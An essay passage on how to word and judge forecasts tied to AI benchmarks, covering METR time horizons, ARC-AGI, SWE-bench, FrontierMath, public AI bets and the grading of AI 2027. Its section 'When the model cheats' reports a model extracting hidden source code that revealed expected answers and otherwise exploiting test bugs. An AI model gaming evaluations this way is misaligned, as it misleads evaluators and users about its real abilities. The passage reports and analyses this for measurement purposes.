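METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, times them, and estimates the time for the rest. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one, where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

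When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models usually finish several times faster than people.

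In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73, and corrected the description or human completion time of 53 others. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the new suite, Opus 4.5's time horizon rose to 320 minutes.

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program, which had been penalising steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The suite has few tasks hard enough for the strongest models to fail, so their 50 percent point depends heavily on how the curve extends beyond the data, and a shallower curve puts that point at a longer task length. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

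| What the forecast names | Opus 4.5 | Above five hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, Vivaria | 289 minutes | no |
| Original tasks, Inspect | 270 minutes | no |
| Time Horizon 1.1 as published in January 2026 | 320 minutes | yes |
| Time Horizon 1.1 after the March 2026 correction | between 256 and 320 minutes | only if the cut was under 6.25 percent |

The range in the last row comes from applying METR's "up to 20 percent" to 320 minutes. METR publishes its data, so a resolver could look up the exact value, but only after deciding which row the forecast refers to.

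METR didn't shift the goalposts, because it announced and explained each revision. The forecaster would be shifting them if she had meant the original suite and then claimed January's 320 minutes as a success without mentioning that the suite had changed.

The measure was also too imprecise for a five-hour threshold. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the original suite and from 170 to 729 on the new one, so five hours (300 minutes) was well inside both. The criteria could have required the bottom of the interval to exceed five hours, and the answer in January would then have been no on either suite.

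METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, as Aigazine reported, and the March correction lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes. A forecast of "above 12 hours" would have changed from correct to incorrect, missing by one minute. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval after the correction as 5 to 66 hours and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

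### Freezing, following and bridging

A forecaster can tie a forecast to one version of a benchmark, so that only the original tasks and software count. This preserves the forecast's meaning, but any errors in the test remain, and somebody must still be willing and able to run it. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, partly because some of the others were no longer available. A frozen test can also become too easy. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to reliably resolve a forecast of "above 40 hours on Time Horizon 1.1".

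A forecast that follows the maintainer's latest version includes the corrections, but the forecaster then has to predict how the maintainer will change the benchmark. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Someone who wrote "METR's latest measure" into a forecast in September could not have known that such tasks were coming.

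The third choice is to report both versions and connect them with results for the same models on both. A good comparison changes one thing at a time. In METR's comparison, Opus 4.5 lost 19 minutes when only the software changed and gained 50 when the tasks changed as well, so the new tasks account for the overall rise. Some of these differences are due to chance. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from 122 to 164 minutes on the original tasks when METR changed the software.

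A bridge rarely gives a single conversion factor. From the old suite to the new one, Opus 4.5's score rose by 11 percent and GPT-5's by 55 percent, while the score of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The forecaster's five-hour threshold becomes 5 hours 32 minutes on the new suite if she uses Opus 4.5's ratio, and 7 hours 45 minutes if she uses GPT-5's. She should therefore decide in advance which models will form the bridge, preferably ones that score close to the threshold.

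Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones also made progress look faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, treated faster progress as the most relevant news in the January update. It compared the old estimate of a doubling every seven months, which covers models since 2019, with a recent pace of about ten times a year. But the original suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, and

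2^(365 ÷ 109) = 10 times a year.

The new suite gives 89 days, or 17 times a year. The faster pace was therefore visible before METR changed the tasks, and only the step from 10 to 17 came with the new version. (Newsroom America makes a related mistake when it credits the original chart with a doubling every four months. That chart showed seven.)

Some corrections affect a forecast of the doubling time less than a forecast of the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. Even the smaller rise would lift Opus 4.5's original horizon from 289 minutes to 370, past the five-hour threshold,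 without anyone running the model again. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time, since METR's new suite shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by a fifth.

### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three time horizons from one set of runs. In its June report, METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

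| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three results pass a five-hour threshold, but the result under the standard rule fails a 24-hour threshold that the other two pass.

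The standard rule makes sense if the forecast is about useful work, because an employer who asks for a program doesn't want a stolen answer. But the rule may understate what Sol can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have shown where Sol's limit was, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work.

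METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. A forecast that specifies METR's standard method would resolve to 11.3 hours, so it should also specify whether a figure counts when its publisher doesn't consider it robust. METR may also publish no figure for a model, because it aims to publish only estimates it can stand behind. In September 2026, its tracker still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

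### Repairing a test and replacing it

A repair makes a benchmark measure what its maintainer already claimed it measured. One way to recognise a repair is to ask whether the maintainer could describe the error without mentioning any model's score. A wrong answer in the key passes this check, and so does METR's mistake in March, but a test being too easy for the models does not. That can be an excellent reason to build another test, but a forecast about the old test shouldn't carry over to the new one.

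For Time Horizon 1.1, METR repaired tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring and extended the suite, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have a measured human time. A forecaster could accept the repairs and still object to the extension, but METR's headline figure combines the effects of both changes.

The revision of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, came closer to only fixing errors. The original set, released in July 2025, had 50 problems, and the best score at release was about 5 percent. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems (Epoch AI, 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports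 that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set that September.

If all seven missing problems had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than

43 ÷ 50 = 86 percent

on the original set. A forecast of "90 percent on the original Tier 4" would then have been impossible to meet, however good the machine. Dropping the seven would also raise other scores. A model with 20 correct answers would go from 40 percent to 47 without solving anything new. That is far too small to explain the rise from 5 percent to 97.6, although corrected answer keys could have helped the early models a little more.

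SWE-bench Verified had similar errors. It has 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model has to write a fix that passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass their tests, a model that solved every problem correctly would score at most about 84 percent.

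OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A forecast of "90 percent on SWE-bench Verified" might therefore have come true because a model had memorized the expected fixes. The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests lax enough to accept bad solutions. Fixing only the errors it found would raise scores, even if the benchmark had just as many errors that inflated them.

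OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified and pointed developers to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 1,865 problems from Scale AI. OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation too. If a forecast had been tied to "the coding benchmark that OpenAI recommends", its target would have changed even though its wording stayed the same.

ARC-AGI is the clearest example of a benchmark being replaced. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that a machine that solved them as well as people do could learn from a handful of demonstrations to do a wide range of other tasks that normally need human-like fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something unfamiliar. The second version, from 2025, kept the grids and made the puzzles harder.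 The third, from March 2026, consists of interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting.

People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, but the best AI score at launch was 0.5 percent. In July 2026 ARC Prize verified two scores for Claude Opus 5: 97.5 percent on the first version and 30.16 percent on the third. No conversion factor could sensibly connect those. Someone who forecast in 2024 that AI would solve ARC-AGI was right about the test that existed then, and a critic who cites the third version to deny it is shifting the goalposts. The critic would have a better case against Chollet's claim of 2019, because a machine that had learned to pick up new tasks so easily should have done better at the games. (ARC Prize hasn't called Astra AGI either, despite its much higher score.)

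A company's internal figures can also replace a benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours had risen from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. That implies a 50 percent time horizon of roughly two or three hours. In the spring, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do.

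OpenAI's figure can't resolve a forecast about METR's, because the two measures cover different tasks. METR explains that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's results also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for some kinds of programming. Naam is right that people use METR's chart to forecast real work, and OpenAI's figures are a good reason to be more careful when doing so.

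### Two scores on the same day

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the third version of ARC-AGI, both from 3 September 2026. It scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and so allows like-for-like comparisons. It scored 99.9 percent with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which let it use context-management features that OpenAI designed. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long game can exceed that limit. Context management is the choice of what to keep, shorten or drop, and it can determine whether the model still has what it learned a hundred moves earlier.

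The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) is partly right, because both tests used the same model, but the model still had to play the games. A forecaster has to choose which score to use before the results come out. The Standard score is the fair one for comparing Astra with a rival, while the higher score may be closer to the truth if the forecast is about what a customer could do with OpenAI's full product.

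### What the forecast must name

Besides the threshold and the date, a forecast that uses a benchmark should specify the seven things in this table.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version | Opus 4.5 measured 289 minutes on METR's original suite and 320 on the next |
| Split, or which part of the test counts | Opus 4.6 measured 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones |
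| Harness | Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Attempts | GPT-5 would pass about half of certain METR tasks on average, but two-thirds if one success in several attempts were enough |
| Cost limit | METR stops each run at a limit on time and on tokens, so a bigger budget could raise a score |
| Who runs it | METR doesn't measure every model, while a company that tests its own can choose which results to publish |
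| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol measured 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

The split matters because developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or not. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't done so with Opus 4.6. METR found that almost all of the difference came from a few public tasks about improving AI programs, which Opus 4.6 does especially well. It suspects that the gap mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. The private tasks are still the better choice for a forecaster who wants to rule out memorised answers, though a smaller set makes the result noisier.

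On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR averages the results of all attempts. A company that reports whether any attempt succeeded would count the mixed third as passes, which would raise the score without improving the model.

Time horizons also need a success rate. In METR's formula, the 80 percent horizon is

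*h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6, so the 80 percent horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50 percent horizon.

With these details settled, the forecast about Opus 4.5 could have read:

> METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent time horizon will be above five hours. The estimate must come from METR's original 170 tasks, public and private, run in Vivaria with METR's usual harness, number of attempts and limits on time and tokens. Cheating counts as failure. If METR corrects an error in its calculations by 31 March 2026, the corrected value counts. If METR changes the tasks or the software, the result from the original version counts, and the forecaster will report the new result beside it. If METR publishes no estimate by that date, the forecast is void.

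The answer is no, because the original version gave 289 minutes, and corrections like the one METR made in March lower the horizons of strong models. The forecaster would still report the January figure of 320 minutes, labelled as a Time Horizon 1.1 result.

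## Judging a forecast at its deadline

Most people who make forecasts don't write detailed criteria, and even detailed criteria can leave something to decide at the deadline. Ruth and Tom still disagree about the forecast the engineer gave Ashby's local newspaper in 2026, that drones would be delivering in the town by 2030. Suppose they ask the town librarian to decide.

### The judge's procedure

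The librarian first finds the 2026 article and notes the exact wording and the date, rather than relying on what Ruth and Tom remember or what the engineer now says she meant. People forget a forecast's terms even when they have bet money on it. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* describes a 2011 bet that named an official table of US education statistics as its source. Caplan, an economist who bets often, forgot the end date and thought he had another year to wait, and it was the man who had lost to him who worked out that the bet was over.

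Next, before she checks what happened, the librarian lists the ways a sensible person could have read the forecast in 2026. If she waits, the reading that fits the facts may seem obvious. In June 2016, just after Britain voted to leave the European Union, readers argued over another of Caplan's bets in comments preserved by Econlib (2016). Some told him he had lost. Others replied that the bet was about Britain leaving, and that a vote showed only that it intended to. Anyone could have listed both readings before the referendum.

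She then gathers evidence for every reading, preferably from records kept for another purpose, such as the hospital's flight logs. She rules on each reading separately.

| Reading of "drones will be delivering by 2030" | Evidence | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying any goods, by the end of 2030 | hospital flights from spring 2030 | right |
| Carrying any goods, by the start of 2030 | no flights yet | wrong |
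| A public service, by the end of 2030 | first orders in March 2031 | wrong |
| A public service, by the start of 2030 | first orders in March 2031 | wrong |

Finally, the judge publishes her rulings with her reasons. It also helps to state what evidence would change her mind, so that someone who disagrees can dispute a particular piece of evidence instead of her good faith. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

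### Independent judges, blinded judges and void questions

If judging a forecast only requires checking a measurement, almost anyone can do it, provided the record is public. An independent judge is needed when the ruling takes discretion and the person making it would gain from one answer. Forecasters who grade themselves gain reputation if they rule that they were right, and critics who grade them may gain it by ruling otherwise.

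When a judge has to assess the quality of work such as an essay, a picture or a legal brief, she should be blinded to whether a person or a machine produced it. Nobody can hide a famous event from a judge, but someone can remove the forecaster's name from the wording before she sees it. The librarian could also show the article to people from another county who know nothing about drones in Ashby and ask them what it predicts. If four in ten choose the reading in the first row of her table, she has an estimate of how readers understood the forecast that doesn't depend on the outcome.

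A judge should declare a question void if a condition in the original forecast was not met, or if the necessary evidence doesn't exist and the criteria don't say what to do without it. She shouldn't void a question just because two readings give different answers, since she can publish both answers. Forecasters can abuse voiding to improve their records. One with five hits and five misses has a success rate of 50 percent, but if he finds reasons to void three of the misses, it rises to 71 percent. Anyone who publishes a track record should list the void questions too.

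### Excuses for a failed forecast

From the 1980s onwards, Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from experts on politics and economics and went back to them once the outcomes were known. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes the "belief system defenses" of experts whose forecasts had failed. Few of them concluded that they had misunderstood the world. These defenses can be valid, but each needs evidence.

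Some experts said they had been almost right. A forecaster who had expected Quebec to vote for independence in 1995 could point out that the separatists lost by about one percentage point. This defence works only if the miss can be measured in the quantity that was forecast. Someone who had predicted a scientific gain of 1 at the National Ignition Facility by the end of 2021 could cite the August 2021 shot, which reached 0.7, and the December 2022 shot, which reached 1.5. The forecast would still be wrong, but it would deserve more respect than one that missed by a factor of a hundred.

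Others said that they were wrong only about the timing. This concedes a good deal, since the date is half of a dated forecast. The claim also can't be checked until the event happens, so the forecaster should at least name a new date. Once the event has happened, a judge can compare the delay with how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Turing looked 50 years ahead and his forecast came true 25 years late, half the original wait, so it is fair to say that he was wrong only about the timing. The same can't be said of Cockcroft, who thought fusion might take ten years to break even. On the most generous count it took 54 years longer than that, more than five times the original wait.

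An expert may also say that the conditions for a forecast were not met. This is acceptable if the original forecast stated the condition, as the 1976 American fusion plan did with its budgets, and a record shows that the condition was not met.

Blaming an outside shock is a similar defence, except that the forecaster never mentioned the event because he couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. If an earthquake destroyed the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, a forecaster could fairly blame it for a missed AI date, provided that progress had been on schedule until then. He couldn't so easily blame a new law restricting AI, because people have discussed such laws for years and a forecast of when something will happen should allow for them.

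Finally, some experts said they had made the right mistake. During the Cold War, for instance, overestimating the Soviet threat could seem safer than underestimating it. This reasoning can justify a decision but not a probability. Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million on defences against an AI-assisted attack that would otherwise cost it $20 million. The defences are worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 5 percent. An adviser who thinks the chance is 10 percent should say so and recommend buying them. If he says 70 percent to make sure the hospital acts, and no attack comes, the purchase may still have been wise, but his forecast was bad. An expert can support a claim to have made the right mistake with a note, written before the outcome, of the harm expected from each kind of error.

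Tetlock also found that experts who had been right were much less willing to say they had almost been wrong. A judge can therefore test an excuse by asking whether the forecaster would accept it from a rival, or would give up one of his own successes for the same reason.

### Hindsight

In 1972, before President Nixon travelled to Beijing and Moscow, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Because of this hindsight bias, a forecaster's memory of having "basically predicted" something is poor evidence that they did.

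Hindsight bias also affects judges. After an event, they easily see the signs that pointed towards it and forget those that pointed elsewhere. A forecaster who gave the event a 20 percent chance then looks foolish, although a judge would need a set of her forecasts to find out whether events she gives a 20 percent chance happen more than 20 percent of the time. For a single forecast, the best protection is to judge what the forecaster could have known using only documents from before the deadline.

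### Scott Alexander's image bet

Public bets on AI are useful cases because the parties wrote down their terms and wanted to win. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a commenter, Vitor, $100 that AI image generators would learn to combine objects as instructed within three years. At the time, generators asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought truly solving this might be as hard as building general AI.

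*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) recounts a bet whose terms fixed five image prompts. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won, citing pictures from Google's Imagen. Commenters objected that the pictures were not quite right. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to rate them, and they accepted only one. Alexander then agreed to wait for the deadline.

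| Prompt | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Surge) | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 (Surge) | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 (Alexander) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 (Alexander, with Gwern's approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder holding a key | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
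| Digital art: child riding a llama with a bell on its tail | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3D render: astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The dispute arose from the strict-sounding phrase "correct in every particular", which doesn't settle whether a globe on a llama's tail is a bell or whether an orange ball is red. The raters said no to both in 2022. In 2025 Gwern accepted a ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, so even the final verdict required some discretion. The date clause ended the argument, because the test was due in June 2025 and Alexander was not entitled to claim victory before then. By the deadline the pictures were good enough that strict and lenient judges would probably have agreed.

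Different people's grades had already started to converge. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, by a reader, gave Imagen 3 four out of five. Alexander, probably looking at the same pictures, gave it three. They disagreed about the fox, but either score would have won the bet.

Alexander writes that, in retrospect, the judges seem to have been right to reject the earlier models. They may well have been, but he had since seen much better pictures, which could make the 2022 ones look worse than they did at the time. The reasons the raters gave in 2022 are better evidence, because the raters hadn't seen the later pictures.

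The clause allowing ten images was generous. If a model gets each picture right only 10 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent,

and its chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts is 77 percent. A model that usually failed could therefore have won the bet. ChatGPT didn't need the help, since it produced all five pictures on the first try. But it still failed a harder prompt that Alexander wrote afterwards, with a fox, a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. He won the bet as written, while the broader claim that AI has mastered the skill is only partly true.

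### Caplan's exams

In January 2023 Caplan reported that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm. He had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted a challenge from Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, with one attempt at each. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five.

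Caplan grades the exams himself, which could lead to a dispute. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok. Tabarrok can't change a grade. He can only exclude the exam and substitute the most recent earlier one, which Caplan will also grade. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is void and Barnett gets his money back. Blind grading would have been a simpler protection, with an assistant typing out the AI's and the students' answers in the same format and mixing them together.

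So far Caplan has graded against his own interest. Three months after the bet, *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, the fourth-highest mark. He wondered whether his blog post about the exam was in the training data. To rule that out, he tried a new exam for a course he had never taught, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reported that GPT-4 got the highest mark. Barnett had also graded GPT-4 on the original exam, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and gave it an A while trying to be as nitpicky as Caplan. The two men stood to gain from opposite results, so their agreement is more convincing than either man's grade alone.

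Caplan's bet requires an A on at least five of six exams, so two good results don't settle it. An AI with an 80 percent chance of an A on each exam would still lose the bet about a third of the time. It has to succeed on almost every exam at the first attempt, whereas Alexander's terms required only one success and allowed many attempts.

### Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet on ten tasks is open until the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by then. Marcus estimates that Astra might manage one or two, but the judges have not ruled on any task. The published terms don't name the judges.

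The odds are unusual. Marcus and Brundage agreed that Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he lost, and that Marcus would give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he lost. On money alone, Brundage should accept that only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least

20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) = 91 percent.

Forecasters on Metaculus had put it at 17 percent. But both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charities. That makes the odds weaker evidence of how confident Brundage was.

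The note that made the proof-conversion task easier has probably prevented one argument, because it specifies that the AI has to convert all 20 papers in the test. But it still lists the number of pages the AI might have to read from other papers as "TBA".

The feasibility clause is the most likely to cause a dispute. The judges must decide whether AI could do a task at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This is fair to Brundage, because companies may not bother to test AI on film plots, but the judges would then be ruling on an experiment that didn't take place. The terms give them "broad discretion" and as many months as they need, so they will reach a verdict, but it may not convince the loser.

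A newer wager avoids most of this by using an economic statistic. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person, after inflation, would grow by at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak. Without that clause, they could win after a 10 percent slump and a 15 percent recovery, which would leave output only 3.5 percent above where it started.

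### How the AI 2027 forecasters graded themselves

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first months with what had happened.

For the predictions with numbers, the group estimated a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The results varied widely:

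- On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the scenario expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, which is 2.5 of the 13 points, or about a fifth of the predicted rise.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, so a rise that should have taken about two months took six.

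The group's headline figure was about 65 percent, which the forecasters got by averaging their results by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent. The forecasters thought these methods gave too much weight to computing power, which was mostly on schedule and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions. Their choice made their own forecast look worse, which counts in their favour, and they published the alternatives.

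The choice of average has practical consequences. The scenario's 2027 takeoff begins 21 months after publication, so at a constant pace it would begin

21 ÷ pace

months after April 2025. A pace of 65 percent gives December 2027. The lowest average that the group reported, 58 percent, gives April 2028, and the highest, 84 percent, gives May 2027. The same evidence can therefore move the date by 11 months, depending on how the grader combines it.

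The forecasters also had to decide which prediction to judge, because a graph they had shared of how long a task AI could complete contained an error. They reported that progress ran at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph and 1.04 times the pace their model should have produced. A judge who follows the forecast as originally presented would use 0.66, because readers in 2025 saw that graph, but 1.04 is a better test of the model behind it.

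The graders had more room to be lenient on predictions without numbers. In the scenario, AI agents took instructions through workplace chat programs. The graders didn't see especially heavy use of those programs, but they judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct because agents were working more independently. They were stricter about the race between companies. In the scenario, rivals were three to nine months behind the leader, while the graders now estimated the gap at two months at most. One reader asked how they could grade that prediction without naming the leader.

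In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, which Kokotajlo summarised as about 75. AI progress may have sped up since the first grading, but the graders also changed the list of predictions. They report removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable in a report on current progress. However, the graders would have had to score the same list both times to show how much of the rise from 65 to 75 came from faster progress.

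They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. Such a revision can make a forecast look worse than it was. Suppose forecasters believe that AI makes research 20 percent faster and predict that the speed-up will double to 40 percent. They later decide that it was only 10 percent at the start and has now doubled to 20 percent. They were right that it would double, but a grader who compares the current level with their original starting estimate would record no progress.

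The forecasters erred most in predicting how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but people rarely question a measure when it confirms their forecast.

By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an effect that large less than a 4 percent chance. They admitted the error and listed possible causes. Their new calculation doesn't replace the August grade, because it covers only one measure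 at one company and because METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

Outsiders disagree with the group in both directions. Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks AI probably won't replace human AI researchers in 2027, but he also complains that many people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that the scenario's authors moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. FutureSearch isn't a neutral judge either, because it had published a later date of its own.

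The AI Futures Project's grading is more open than most, but it still has the main problem with self-grading. The same people chose the predictions, the measures, the average and the exclusions, mostly after they could see the results. They also use the grade to adjust their next forecast, so an error in one carries over into the other. An outside grader could make those choices beforehand and compare *AI 2027* with other forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project, analyses a survey that allows such a comparison. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 percent, which both they and *AI 2027* had overestimated.

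### Scoring a forecast that has two readings

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast of a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics. None did, so the score is 0.6² = 0.36. The same page rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false". His claim can't have a Brier score, because "probably" isn't a number and "mostly false" is neither 0 nor 1.

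The Ashby engineer's forecast is easier to score. Suppose she told the newspaper that she was 70 percent sure. The event happened under the loose reading, which counts any goods delivered by the end of 2030, but not under the strict one, which requires a service that residents could use.

| Reading | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Strict | 0 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

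Four in ten of the people the librarian asked had chosen the loose reading. If she gives it a weight of 40 percent and the strict reading the other 60, the expected score is

0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33.

But the engineer can't score 0.33 on either reading. The figure also depends heavily on the weights. A judge who gave the loose reading 80 percent of the weight would report 0.17, and one who gave it 20 percent would report 0.41. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, so the first judge would conclude that the engineer did better than that and the second that she did worse.

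If the librarian picks one reading, she hides the disagreement. If she reports "0.09 to 0.49, depending on whether the hospital flights count", readers can see what the disagreement is about and apply their own weights. The engineer beats the coin toss only if the loose reading gets more than 60 percent of the weight. The librarian can also report the weighted average of 0.33 if she explains why she gave the loose reading 40 percent. She should leave out far-fetched readings, because they could stretch the range to include almost any score.

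Partial credit is a tempting shortcut. If the librarian called the forecast "40 percent right" and used 0.4 as the outcome, the score would be

(0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09,

exactly what the engineer would get if the loose reading were the only one. The shortcut rewards her for an outcome near her probability, when the real uncertainty is about what she predicted.

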